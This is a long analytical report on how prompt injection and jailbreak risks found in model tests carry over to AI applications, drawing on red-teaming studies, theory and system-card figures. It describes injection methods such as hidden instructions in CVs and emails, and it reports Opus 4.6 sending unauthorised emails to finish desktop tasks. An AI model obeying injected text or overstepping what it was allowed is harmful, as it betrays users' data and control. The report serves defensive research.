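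The pilot provides good evidence of how organisations test applications, but only weak evidence of what those tests find. The organisers did not ask to see the results, so the main report contains no failure rates. Because the pilot did not test the underlying models separately, it also cannot show how many failures a model-level test would have missed.

NIST's Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme is better designed for that comparison. It separates model testing, red teaming and field testing. In field testing, people use an application much as they would in everyday life. This could show, for example, whether people who use an email assistant stop opening the original messages. If they do, a missing detail in a summary becomes more serious, even though neither the model nor the application has changed.

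### Late, costly and soon out of date

One argument for starting with the model is that application tests come late. By the time a product is ready to test from end to end, its developer has chosen a model and built the software around it, so a serious finding may force the team to redo much of that work. Majumdar and colleagues recommend starting early, which partly answers this objection. Before anyone writes code for an email assistant, reviewers can ask whether it needs permission to send messages at all. But at that stage they can only reason about the product, because there is nothing to attack yet.

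Application tests also take a lot of labour and money. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that red teaming takes much more human effort than running a benchmark, and each application needs its own test. The AI Verify Foundation reports that testers in Singapore struggled to install their tools on the organisations' networks in the short time available. A report by a testing firm and a non-profit, described in Tech Edition's *Resaro and Partnership on AI push for practical AI quality assurance*, lists the cost and limited scalability of custom evaluation among the obstacles to measuring AI quality. Microsoft's red team has automated part of the work with its open-source tool PyRIT, which can vary prompts, run attacks and score the responses, but people still have to decide which harms matter for a given product.

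The results are also hard to compare. The financial software company Unique took part in the Singapore pilot. *AI Verify Foundation*, its account of the exercise, reports that small samples weakened the statistics and that scores were difficult to interpret without comparable baselines. Unique also limited the testers' access to the product's internal parts, partly to protect its intellectual property.

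Singapore AISI suggests comparing a product with its own earlier version, with people doing the same job, or with similar systems. It also advises developers to name some failures they will not accept, however rare, and to fix every instance that testing reveals. This advice can help a company decide whether to release its email assistant, but it is less useful to a customer choosing between two assistants if different firms have tested them on different emails. A shared model benchmark allows a direct comparison of the models, but not of the assistants.

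Finally, the results of an application test go out of date when the product changes. An assistant's behaviour may also change even if its developer does nothing, because the services it connects to have changed or people have started using it differently. Model tests have a similar weakness, since a provider can update its model, but an application has more parts that can change. Singapore AISI recommends monitoring a product after release and keeping a regression set, which is a set of tests that the developer reruns after each change. Rerunning old tests takes much less work than repeating the whole exercise and can catch a known failure that has returned, but it may miss a new failure that the change has introduced.

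## The case for designing as if some failures will remain

Red teamers can test a model, and then an email assistant built on it, for months and still miss an email that would get past the assistant's safeguards. Both kinds of testing reduce risk because developers can fix the failures that red teamers find, but neither can show that no failures remain. A third view is therefore that developers should assume the model will sometimes fail and limit the harm the product can do when it does.

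David C concludes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that if a product's security cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for a language model.

### One stream of text

This view is most persuasive for prompt injection. NIST compares prompt injection to SQL injection, a database flaw that has a reliable fix. The developer sends the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, and the database engine never executes the text. David C thinks the comparison is dangerous because it suggests that language models have a similar fix. A model predicts the next token from its whole input, regardless of who wrote each part. If a job applicant hides a sentence in a CV telling a recruiter's model to approve the application, nothing inside the model enforces the distinction between the recruiter's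 instructions and the text it is supposed to assess.

Developers can label the CV as data or warn the model about it. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes such labels as useful but not a hard security boundary. *StruQ* (2024) proposed giving the model separate inputs for instructions and data, and training it to treat them differently. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) notes that adaptive attacks later defeated this defence.

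*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) changes how the model itself represents data. Models represent each token as a list of numbers, and ASIDE rotates the lists for tokens in data, so a word in an email starts out with a different representation from the same word in an instruction. The altered models separated instructions from data better and resisted more prompt injections, even without dedicated safety training. They still had to learn to treat the two representations differently, so the change doesn't guarantee that they will.

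Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, argue that training alone can never provide one while a model processes trusted and untrusted text together. In part of their proof, an ideal observer sees only the model's internal representation of some text and must guess whether the text came from a trusted source. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, the observer's lowest possible error rate is ½(1 − *TV*). *TV* is the total variation distance between the distributions of representations that the two kinds of text produce. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they never overlap. At a distance of 0.98, the observer would be wrong 1 percent of the time.

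Pant and colleagues assume, but do not prove, that the patterns overlap in representations deep inside the model. Their result rules out only perfect prevention, so a model's failures could still be very rare. The result also does not apply where separate software decides which actions to allow.

Bullwinkel and colleagues advise developers to assume that a model that receives untrusted input will produce arbitrary output, including any private information in that input. For the email assistant, this means planning for a summary that could contain any link, or any detail from the other emails in the same prompt.

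### How a prompt brings out rare behaviour

Bullwinkel and colleagues base this rule partly on a theorem about language models in general. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, score every sentence from −1 to +1 for some behaviour, such as politeness. They then treat the model's output as a mixture of an ill-behaved component, P₋, and a well-behaved one, P₊:

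P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

The training text came from many sources, some polite and some abusive, and the components reflect those differences. The weight of the ill-behaved component before anyone enters a prompt is α, which safety training can make tiny.

A prompt changes the weights. If the ill-behaved component would be more likely than the well-behaved one to produce the text in the prompt, the model shifts towards the ill-behaved component when it continues that text:

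weight of P₋ ÷ weight of P₊ = α/(1 − α) × P₋(prompt)/P₊(prompt)

Wolf and colleagues assume that the two components remain distinguishable, meaning that each further sentence typical of P₋ adds, on average, more than a fixed amount β to the logarithm of the last ratio. The ratio then grows exponentially with prompt length while α stays fixed, so a long enough prompt can overcome any α above zero.

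To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the ill-behaved component starts with a weight of one in a million, and each sentence of the prompt is 20 times as likely under that component as under the other.

| Sentences in the prompt | Weight of the ill-behaved component |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% |
| 3 | 0.8% |
| 4 | 14% |
| 5 | 76% |
| 6 | 98% |

Let γ be a negative number that the ill-behaved component's average score never exceeds, for any prompt. The theorem shows that some prompt of (1/β)(ln 1/α + ln 1/ε + ln 4) sentences brings the expected score of the model's next sentence below γ + ε, where ε is a chosen margin. With the invented numbers, β is about 3, and a margin of 0.1 gives 5.8 sentences, close to the table. Because this length grows only with the logarithm of 1/α, training that made the ill-behaved component a thousand times rarer would lengthen the prompt by only 2.3 sentences.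 A model that behaves almost perfectly in ordinary use can therefore still misbehave when given a short adversarial prompt.

Some common precautions also give limited protection. Wolf and colleagues prove that a system prompt telling the model to behave well lengthens the required attack roughly in proportion to the prompt's length. Generating *n* answers and keeping the best-behaved one adds only (ln *n*)/β sentences to the attack.

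They tested the theory on Meta's Llama 2 models. They could not extract a model's real components, so they used a copy fine-tuned to behave badly as a stand-in. Their estimates of α for Llama models ranged from about one in 66 million down to one in ten trillion. Even so, they calculated that about three sentences would be enough to make the 13-billion-parameter chat model behave badly, and its behaviour changed at about that length. They also found signs that safety training makes bad behaviour rarer but more distinct, and so easier to bring out, though they leave this as a conjecture.

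Bullwinkel and colleagues describe the result as covering any output with a non-zero probability, which omits the condition that the model must have a lasting ill-behaved component for a prompt to bring out. If a model insulted its user in one reply in a million, purely at random, it would have no such component, and no prompt could make the insult more likely. A real model may contain components that grow more alike as the prompt gets longer, in which case an attacker might need far more text. Prompts also have a maximum length, although limiting them to a few sentences would make most products useless.

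The theorem therefore makes Microsoft's rule a prudent assumption, but it does not prove that an attacker can obtain every possible output. It also covers only the text a model produces, and other software can still control whether that text leads to any action.

### Limiting what the model can do

OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* (March 2026) observes that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble the manipulation of people. Since filters cannot reliably recognise manipulation, OpenAI wants systems that limit the damage even when an attack succeeds.

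The simplest limit is least privilege, an old security principle under which each part of a system gets only the permissions its task requires. An assistant that only summarises email does not need permission to send any. David C recommends a version for language models, taken from an online discussion, in which a model processing someone's text has its privileges reduced to that person's. A stranger cannot send messages from the user's account, so a model reading the stranger's email should not be able to either.

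*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar rule. Once an agent has read untrusted input, the design must make it impossible for that input to trigger any action with harmful side effects. The paper describes six designs that partly achieve this and applies several of them to an email and calendar assistant.

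In one design, the model commits to a plan before it reads anything untrusted. If the user asks it to send today's schedule to their boss, it plans to read the calendar and then email the boss. An instruction hidden in a calendar entry cannot add a third step, but it can still change what the email says. Another design has a model without tools read the untrusted text for a second model that can use tools. Ordinary software passes results between them, so the second model sees only placeholder names and never the text itself. An attacker can still trick the model that reads the text into drafting a misleading reply.

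Developers can also put fixed rules outside the model. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a Microsoft system that labels each piece of data as trusted or untrusted and as public or confidential. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to summarize recent project emails and send the summary to their manager, but one of the emails contains an instruction to forward mail to an outsider. Once that email is in the model's context, FIDES blocks any email to an external address. With suitable rules, FIDES stopped every prompt injection in AgentDojo, a public benchmark of simulated tasks for agents, while practical attacks succeeded when the rules were off.

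Aljumaily and colleagues compared how often models proposed an attacker's action with how often the system allowed it. In 156 trials on each of two small open models, the models proposed the action in 64 and 84 percent of trials, but a monitor that allowed only actions tied to the user's task let it through in only 1.3 and 7.7 percent. The quality of the monitor's rules mattered. Of 33 attack variants that would have caused harm, a monitor with simple checks would have allowed 18, one with more careful checks 6, and the task-based one 1. The trials with real models used only fixed attacks, so they do not show how well the monitor would work against an attacker who adapts to it.

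Such rules are weakest when the harm lies inside a permitted action, such as an email to the right person with a bad link in it. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) tested attacks like this, which mostly change a detail of something the user requested. Rules about which tools the agent could use blocked none of them. Only rules that checked the details of each action blocked any, but many details have to vary from task to task. A separate component that removed suspicious content before the model read it did better. It fully removed 52.7 to 59.5 percent of the attacks it examined.

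*INFUSE* (2026) offers stronger counter-evidence. It adapted two systems of outside rules to agents that run commands on a computer. Neither clearly reduced successful attacks, but a defence inside the model did. The paper limits this finding to its own adaptations. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) gives a more general reason for caution. A guarantee based on tracking data holds only where the data is tracked, and tracking rarely covers everything. Developers who contain a model therefore still have good reason to train it to resist attacks.

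Asking the user to confirm each risky action is an unreliable safeguard because people get tired and attackers can keep asking. A reviewer with an independent 90 percent chance of catching each bad request has an 88 percent chance of approving at least one of 20. When Aljumaily and colleagues simulated a fully compromised model with a human reviewer and no monitor, the attacker always obtained a severe action eventually. Automatically refusing further requests after a set number restored a limit on the harm.

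### Watching the product after release

If some attacks will succeed, the developer needs to notice them. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers should treat failures as expected operating conditions. It bases its approach on endpoint detection and response, in which security teams continuously watch an organisation's computers and follow a set procedure when something goes wrong. A manipulated language model may give a fluent answer that serves the attacker, without the visible symptoms, such as an error message, that ordinary software often shows when it fails.

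Zhang and colleagues list 14 kinds of threat, including manipulation that builds up over many steps, and match each to records that could reveal it. For an email assistant, the developer might log where each retrieved document came from, whether someone had recently altered it, and whether a tool that should return data had returned instructions. Investigators could use these logs to work out how an attack happened. David C adds that attackers usually need several tries to refine an attack, so a run of failed tool requests may be an early warning.

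The case for keeping records is strong, but some of the suggested warning signs would be hard to use in a mailbox. One of them is commands in retrieved text, which colleagues routinely send each other. Full logs would also create a second copy of private emails for the developer to protect. Monitoring often works too late to prevent the first loss, since nobody can take back a confidential message once an outsider has read it.

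### What the limits cost

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can be reliably secure, so their designs deliberately give up some abilities. Tasks are hardest to protect when the agent has to read untrusted text to learn what to do. Costa and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to complete the tasks due today in a to-do app. The agent has to read the list before it can settle on a plan, so anyone else who can add to the list can influence the plan.

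In tests, defences have made agents complete fewer tasks or run more slowly, by widely varying amounts. *NOMOS* (2026) reports a test of Progent, which checks each action against rules written for the user's task. On simulated banking tasks, Progent cut the attack success rate from 46.5 to 5.6 percent, but the agent's success on tasks without an attack fell by 16.7 percentage points. CaMeL, which separates the user's request from untrusted data, completed 77 percent of AgentDojo tasks, according to Aljumaily and colleagues, compared with 84 percent for an undefended system. *AttriGuard* (2026) found that CaMeL and a similar system took between ten and a hundred times as long as an agent with no defence.

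More precise rules can interfere much less with legitimate work. In *NetInjectBench* (2026), which tests agents that manage computer networks, a fixed list of allowed actions blocked all 30 high-impact changes that had proper approval, while a more detailed set of rules allowed all 30. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a defence that usually stops only the offending process or connection, so the agent can detect the failure and try another way. This defence reduced task success by an average of 0.7 percentage points. The two studies used different tasks and attacks, so we cannot use these figures to rank the designs, but they show that containment need not make an agent useless.

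### Making attacks too expensive

In December 2025, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". It still expected to reduce the risk by finding attacks before attackers do and making them harder to carry out. Some attack success rates have since come close to zero. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that all browser attacks failed in 129 test scenarios against Anthropic's Opus 5 and its surrounding safeguards.

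Bullwinkel and colleagues are more hopeful about the long run. They forecast that prompt injections will follow the same course as buffer overflows, a flaw in which a program writes too much data into a section of memory and can end up running an attacker's data as code. Buffer overflows still exist, but developers have largely contained them with several layers of defence.

The history of buffer overflows only partly supports this forecast. Pant and colleagues count roughly three decades of work on the problem, including hardware that prevents data from running as code and programming languages that prevent the error. David C points out that such fixes enforce a separation between data and instructions, which language models lack. Developers can enforce a separation outside the model by deciding which data may influence which actions, so the forecast is more plausible for an assistant's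 actions than for its writing.

Bullwinkel and colleagues think a system can be secure without being perfect if attacking it costs more than the attacker would gain. Each round of testing and repair can raise that cost, as can laws that punish attackers. In January 2025, the researchers judged that most models were still cheap to jailbreak.

Making attacks expensive is a sensible goal, but the cost of one attack is a poor measure of safety when attackers can reuse it. Suppose an injection costs $10,000 to develop and a compromised mailbox is worth $500 to the attacker. Attacking one mailbox would lose money, but sending the same email to 10,000 users would bring in $50,000 even if it worked on only 1 percent of them. Containment reduces what the attacker gains from each success. If the assistant cannot send messages or display working links, the same injection may produce only a misleading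 summary.

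## Whether a model's results predict how an application fails

People who test a model before anyone has built on it expect to learn something about later products. One way to check whether they do is to put the same model in several settings and compare how it fails in each. In early 2026, the technology news site VentureBeat compared the safety reports of three leading developers and found that only Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had published attack success rates by surface. OpenAI and Google had not done so for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3. The evidence therefore comes mostly from one company testing its own models, often with outside help.

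### Opus 4.6 in code and on a desktop

In February 2026, Anthropic published a system card, or safety report, for its new model Claude Opus 4.6. The company had tested the model's resistance to prompt injection with Shade, an adaptive automated attacker from the security firm Gray Swan. In coding environments, none of Shade's attacks worked, even with 200 attempts at each goal and no safeguards around the model.

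The model did much worse when it operated a computer through a graphical user interface (GUI), using windows and buttons as a person would. Single attack attempts succeeded 17.8 percent of the time, and Shade achieved 78.6 percent of its goals at least once within 200 attempts. Additional safeguards lowered these figures to 9.7 and 57.1 percent. All four GUI figures are for the model with extended thinking, which lets it reason at length before acting.

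The attacker changed along with the setting, although VentureBeat described this as the same attack moved from one setting to another. The previous model, Opus 4.5, had resisted every attack in the older GUI test when extended thinking was on, so Anthropic and Gray Swan prepared a stronger version of Shade for the GUI. Opus 4.6 also resisted every attack by the older version with extended thinking on. With the same model and surface, the stronger version raised the success rate from 0 to 78.6 percent. Anthropic gives no coding result for the stronger version.

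The surface on which a model is used may still affect how often attacks succeed. Without extended thinking, the older attacker achieved 7.14 percent of its goals in the GUI and none in coding. Anthropic also notes that an agent in a browser can open pages, fill in forms, click buttons and download files, all of which an attacker can exploit. But the stronger GUI test favored the attacker, because the scenarios were simple and the model could always find the injected text. Anthropic expects attacks to succeed less often in real use.

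Later tests suggest that the zero in coding also depended on the attacker. After Shade found no working attacks on the company's newest models in coding, Gray Swan trained a stronger version against older models, including Opus 4.6. Anthropic reports that 7.03 percent of this attacker's coding attempts succeeded against the newer Opus 4.8, almost the same as the 7.14 percent in the GUI. Against Opus 4.7, Shade succeeded in 60 percent of the coding scenarios within 200 attempts, compared with 7.14 percent of the GUI scenarios. The coding and GUI tests used different attackers and scenarios, so these figures don't show which surface is safer.

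The same thing happened in the browser. In the original tests of Opus 4.6, an automated attacker succeeded in 2.06 percent of 389 scenarios, with ten attempts at each. Professional red teamers then attacked the model in 148 more complex web environments and succeeded at least once in 80.41 percent of them. Anthropic reported the second result in April 2026 in the system card for a newer model, Mythos Preview. Neither test included added safeguards.

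The professionals' attacks also worked against Sonnet 4.6, in 55.41 percent of the environments, but they worked against Mythos Preview in only one environment. That result probably made Mythos Preview look safer than it was, because nobody had designed the attacks for it. Later attacks, developed against Opus 4.7, succeeded against Mythos Preview in 14 percent of environments.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

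The formula for the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, assumes that every attempt has the same chance *p* of working and that no attempt affects another. At the 17.8 percent rate for Opus 4.6 in the GUI, the formula gives a 98 percent chance after 20 attempts and near certainty after 200. Yet for 21.4 percent of its goals, Shade failed on every attempt.

The most likely reason is that some scenarios were much harder to attack than others. Every 200-attempt figure in this test is a multiple of one fourteenth, and Anthropic later stated that its GUI test uses 14 cases. The reported 78.6 percent is 11 out of 14, so Shade presumably broke 11 scenarios and never broke the other three. Suppose those three were immune and each attempt on the others had a 22.7 percent chance of working. The average success rate per attempt over all 14 would then be 17.8 percent. Shade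 would have broken 78.1 percent of the scenarios within 20 attempts, and the next 180 would have added about half a percentage point.

Real scenarios surely vary more than this, but unequal difficulty still gives a lower combined rate than equal difficulty with the same average *p*, because each further increase in *p* adds less to 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* as *p* rises. The formula therefore gives an upper limit if attempts within each scenario are independent. An attacker who learns from failures can exceed that limit, while one who keeps retrying a bad idea will do worse.

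The gap is smaller in a benchmark that Gray Swan built with the British and American governments' AI testing institutes and several developers. It has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks from a red-teaming competition, all of which had worked against several models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports an attack success rate of 0.2 percent for one attempt and 2.0 percent within 15 attempts, for which the formula predicts 3.0 percent. Rounding could explain much of that difference, since a true one-attempt rate of 0.15 percent would give 2.2 percent. The difference for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol is too large for rounding to explain. Its rate was 3.1 percent for one attempt and 20.0 percent within 15, but the formula predicts 38 percent.

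| Model and test | Success rate per attempt | Attempts | Predicted chance of at least one success | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, GUI | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.5, coding | 0.3% | 200 | 45% | 10.0% |
| Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 200 | 67% | 32.5% |
| Opus 5, GUI | 0.54% | 200 | 66% | 7.1% |
| Opus 5, Gray Swan benchmark | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan benchmark | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |

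The Claude models in the table used extended thinking and had no added safeguards. Gray Swan tested GPT-5.6 Sol through its public service, which may include added safeguards.

In the two middle rows for Opus 5, attacks succeeded at almost the same rate in coding and in the GUI, but the coding successes came from 13 of 40 scenarios and the GUI successes all came from one of 14. Shade made 2,800 GUI attempts, of which 0.54 percent, or about 15, succeeded. In the one vulnerable scenario, about 7.5 percent of attempts succeeded, which is 14 times the average. The average would therefore greatly understate the risk to an email assistant that resembled this scenario and overstate it for one that resembled the other 13.

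With so few scenarios, the figures are also imprecise. Even if the 14 GUI scenarios were a random sample of all the tasks that matter, 11 failures would give a 95 percent confidence interval of 49 to 95 percent for the true share. In a GUI test of Opus 4.8, a single success in a scenario that had previously withstood all 200 attempts raised the result by 7.1 percentage points.

### When the application is safer than the model

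A system prompt can make a product safer than the model it uses. Anthropic gave Opus 5 the same kinds of harmful request in two configurations: the API with no system prompt, and claude.ai, the company's consumer chat service, with a nearly final version of its system prompt. The requests covered 16 policy areas in seven languages.

Harmful responses made up 3.66 percent of the model's responses through the API and 1.46 percent on claude.ai, a reduction of 60 percent. However, the model refused more harmless requests on claude.ai, 0.47 percent compared with 0.09 percent through the API. Neither configuration included the real-time monitoring that Anthropic uses in its products, so the comparison covers only part of the application.

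The system prompt may not explain the whole difference, because the API figure combines results with and without thinking, while Opus 5 always thinks on claude.ai. The comparison for Fable 5.1 avoids this problem because that model thinks in both settings. Anthropic reports that its rate of harmless responses rose from 94.67 percent through the API to 99.53 percent on claude.ai, which made harmful responses about 11 times rarer.

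Opus 5 had better API results than Fable 5.1, but Fable 5.1 did better on claude.ai. The claude.ai difference is only about one percentage point, and the score of an older model, Fable 5, changed by about as much between the two system cards. Anthropic attributes such changes to routine updates to the evaluation.

The benefit for Opus 5 also varied by subject. In longer simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm, the share in which the model behaved appropriately throughout rose from 69 percent through the API to 90 percent on claude.ai. The share rose from 86 to 99 percent in conversations about child safety, and was 91 percent in both settings in conversations about elections.

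Testing the model first contributed to these improvements. For example, reviewers had noticed that Opus 5 speculated about users' mental health diagnoses, mainly when it had no system prompt. Anthropic then changed the claude.ai prompt before release to discourage this. The model's results helped the company decide what to fix, but only a test with the new prompt could show whether the fix worked. Companies that build on the API do not get the claude.ai prompt, and Anthropic encourages them to add comparable safeguards.

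Anthropic's tests of Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, its programming tool, are a similar example. Anthropic ran 49 malicious requests ten times each, and the model refused 83.20 percent of the time. When the company added the product's system prompt, with extra instructions, and a reminder to consider whether each file the model opened was malicious, refusals rose to 99.59 percent. The model also completed more legitimate but sensitive requests, 95.59 percent compared with 91.75 percent before, so it had not simply become more reluctant to help.

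### When the application is less safe than the chat

In 2024, researchers reported that models which refused harmful requests in chat complied when they ran as browser agents. This implies that refusal training does not work equally well in every setting.

Anthropic found a related weakness in Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. In new tests, both were unusually easy to misuse through a GUI, and in some cases they knowingly gave small amounts of help towards serious crimes. Anthropic also asked Opus 4.5 to assess Opus 4.6 from internal test results and discussions. Its assessment, which Anthropic called largely fair, was that Opus 4.6 had learned to refuse harmful requests in conversation but did not refuse them as reliably when using tools.

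When operating a desktop, Opus 4.6 sometimes sent unauthorised emails to finish a task, even when the user's request was not malicious. Anthropic found that better instructions reduced this kind of overreach in coding but not when the model used a graphical interface. A company whose assistant operates a webmail page by clicking therefore could not assume that a prompt that worked in a code editor would restrain the assistant there.

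Newer models still behave differently in the two settings. In chat tests through the API, Opus 4.8 had the highest harmless response rate of five recent Claude models, at 97.46 percent, and Opus 5 had the lowest, at 96.34 percent. Anthropic also gave Claude models 112 malicious tasks to carry out on a computer. Opus 5 had the highest refusal rate on these tasks, at 93.75 percent, and Opus 4.8 had the lowest, at 81.70 percent. Opus 4.8 therefore failed to refuse almost three times as many of them as Opus 5.

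These results do not measure the gap that researchers reported in 2024, because the two tests used different requests and a chat response can be harmless without being a refusal. The choice of requests matters even within one setting. Opus 4.6 refused 99.3 percent of the malicious requests in one coding test and 83.20 percent in the Claude Code test, both without added safeguards. A proper comparison would give a model the same harmful goals in chat and as an agent.

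### What carries over

The Opus 5 system card allows a fairer comparison of prompt injection, because it reports results for several models on the same scenarios. The figures here are for models with extended thinking and without added safeguards. The attackers differed from test to test, so the numbers can be compared within a column but not across a row.

| Model | Gray Swan benchmark, success within 15 attempts | Coding, success per attempt | GUI, success per attempt | Browser, success per attempt |
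|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 2.0% | 0.56% | 0.54% | 3.70% |
| Mythos 5 | 2.6% | 0.45% | 0.82% | 29.7% |
| Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | 0.31% | 2.25% | 0.93% |
| Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | 7.03% | 7.14% | 31.5% |

Opus 5 resisted injections better than Opus 4.8 in all four tests. A company that switched its email assistant to the newer model could reasonably have expected fewer successful injections, even without knowing which test most resembled its product. But it could not have predicted how many fewer, because the success rate fell by a factor of less than three on the benchmark and by a factor of about 13 in the GUI.

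Other rankings changed from test to test. Sonnet 5 did worst on the benchmark but best in the browser test. At release, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had achieved the best result yet on a Gray Swan prompt injection benchmark. In the later browser test, attacks succeeded against Mythos 5 in 71 of 129 scenarios, compared with nine for Sonnet 5. Red teamers had developed the browser attacks against Opus 4.7, so the test may have favoured the models that differed most from Opus 4.7.

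A setting that makes a model safer in one application can make it easier to attack in another. Turning on extended thinking lowered the attack success rate per attempt against Opus 4.8 from 17.44 to 7.03 percent in coding, but raised it from 17.8 to 31.5 percent in the browser.

The browser test ran inside Claude Cowork, an Anthropic product, with its safeguards off. With the strongest safeguards on, no attack succeeded against Opus 5, Sonnet 5 or Mythos 5, so the large differences between those models disappeared. The attack success rates without safeguards would have been a poor guide to how often these attacks worked against the protected product.

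Model results are therefore most useful for finding particular weaknesses, which a product is likely to inherit, and for spotting large improvements. A low failure rate is less likely to carry over to the product, which may give the model different tasks or face better attackers. Opus 4.6, for example, had a failure rate near zero in the browser, followed by one above 80 percent.

The consequences of a failure also depend on the application. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* notes that the same text can be harmless in an isolated chatbot and dangerous in an agent that can change a database. The developer of an email assistant can use model tests to choose a model and decide which attacks to try first. The developer still has to test the finished assistant with its own permissions and realistic emails.

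## How much stacked mitigations remove

Most products use several safeguards. An email assistant might combine a model trained to resist prompt injections, a filter that scans incoming mail and a check on each action the model proposes. Each of these lets some attacks through. Published tests give conflicting evidence on whether the combination stops nearly all attacks, and the results depend mostly on whether the attackers could adapt to the defences.

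### Independent layers and overlapping ones

Suppose each of the assistant's three layers misses 10 percent of hostile emails. If the misses are independent, so that an email that gets past one layer is no more likely than any other to get past the next, the miss rates multiply, and 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one email in 1,000, gets past all three. Now suppose the same trick works on both the filter and the model, so every email that gets past the filter also gets past the model. The model then catches nothing the filter missed, and one email in 100 gets through, ten times as many as before. Each layer would still miss 10 percent when tested separately.

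For any two layers A and B:

P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A missed)

To measure the last term, developers have to test B on attacks that have got past A, or test the whole stack, rather than test B alone.

Layers can fail together even when they have no flaw in common, because some attacks are harder to stop than others. Suppose 90 percent of hostile emails are crude and each layer misses only 1 percent of them, while the rest are skilled and each layer misses 91 percent of those. Each layer again misses 10 percent overall. But 7.5 percent of the emails now get past all three, 75 times the 0.1 percent expected from multiplying the three miss rates. An attacker who learns to write only skilled emails gets 75 percent of them through.

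Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026), in *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, measured how often real defences fail on the same requests. They attacked two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, with 300 harmful requests from a public benchmark. Two of their defences change the prompt. Spotlighting marks the user's text as data, and a self-reminder adds a note about the model's safety obligations. When an attacker had ten attempts at each request on Qwen, the self-reminder failed on 73 percent of the requests that defeated spotlighting and, the figures imply, on about 44 percent of those that spotlighting withstood.

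Using the self-reminder and spotlighting together gained little. With one fixed prompt per request, attacks succeeded on 34.0 percent of requests against undefended Qwen, 23.3 percent with the self-reminder and 20.3 percent with spotlighting. If each defence had stopped the same share of attacks in combination as it did alone, the combined rate would have been 13.9 percent, but it was 18.3 percent. Adding a third layer, in which the model rereads its own answer in a fresh context and withholds it if it looks harmful, lowered the rate to 9.7 percent. Bayoumi and colleagues think this check helps more than a second change to the prompt because it does not depend on the model obeying an instruction while it reads the attacker's text. The check still relies on the same model's judgement of what is harmful, so it is not fully independent.

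One layer can also cause the others to be skipped. In an earlier version of this defence, the other layers protected only requests that a classifier flagged as risky. The classifier missed 116 of the 300 harmful requests, which reached the model undefended and accounted for almost three-quarters of the successful attacks. Bayoumi and colleagues removed the classifier and applied the other layers to every request.

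### Anthropic's results with safeguards off and on

Anthropic has tested several of its products with and without their safeguards. In 2025 it tested Claude for Chrome this way, an extension that lets the model operate a web browser. An automated attacker combined known kinds of prompt injection and had 100 attempts in each test environment. Against Opus 4.5 with no safeguards, 8.0 percent of attacks succeeded. The extension's original safeguards lowered this only to 7.6 percent, while an improved set lowered it to 1.4 percent.

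Three other models gave similar results. Across all four, the original safeguards stopped 5 to 22 percent of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, and the improved ones stopped 80 to 86 percent. A product can therefore have safeguards that provide almost no protection. Anthropic wrote that even a 1 percent attack success rate "still represents meaningful risk".

By July 2026 Anthropic's strongest safeguard was auto mode, which has two layers. Probes inspect what the model's tools return, such as a web page or an email, and flag text that looks like an injected instruction. A classifier then blocks dangerous actions. The table gives results from Anthropic's system cards for Opus 5, published in July, and Fable 5.1, published in September. Fable 5.1 is the generally available version of a stronger model. The attacker had ten attempts per scenario in the browser and 200 elsewhere,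 and all the models used extended thinking.

| Test | Model | Safeguards | Success per attempt, off | Success per attempt, on | Scenarios broken, off | Scenarios broken, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser, July | Opus 4.8 | Auto mode | 31.5% | 0.08% | 81 of 129 | 1 of 129 |
| Browser, July | Opus 5 | Auto mode | 3.70% | 0% | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| Browser, September | Fable 5 | Auto mode | 6.04% | 0.09% | 18 of 110 | 1 of 110 |
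| Browser, September | Fable 5.1 | Auto mode | 2.64% | 0% | 10 of 110 | 0 of 110 |
| Desktop, July | Opus 4.8 | Probes only | 7.14% | 5.11% | 7 of 14 | 8 of 14 |
| Desktop, September | Fable 5.1 | Probes only | 0.07% | 0.07% | 2 of 14 | 2 of 14 |
| Coding, July | Opus 4.8 | Probes only | 7.03% | 2.09% | 23 of 40 | 15 of 40 |
| Coding, September, stronger attacker | Fable 5.1 | Probes only | 56.87% | 12.80% | 38 of 40 | 36 of 40 |
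| Coding, September, stronger attacker | Opus 5 | Probes only | 90.93% | 18.21% | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |

The browser results are the best evidence that stacking works. On its own, Opus 4.8 was easy to attack, but auto mode stopped all but one of roughly 400 attempts that would otherwise have succeeded. A company with a weak model and good safeguards could apparently do almost as well as one with a strong model.

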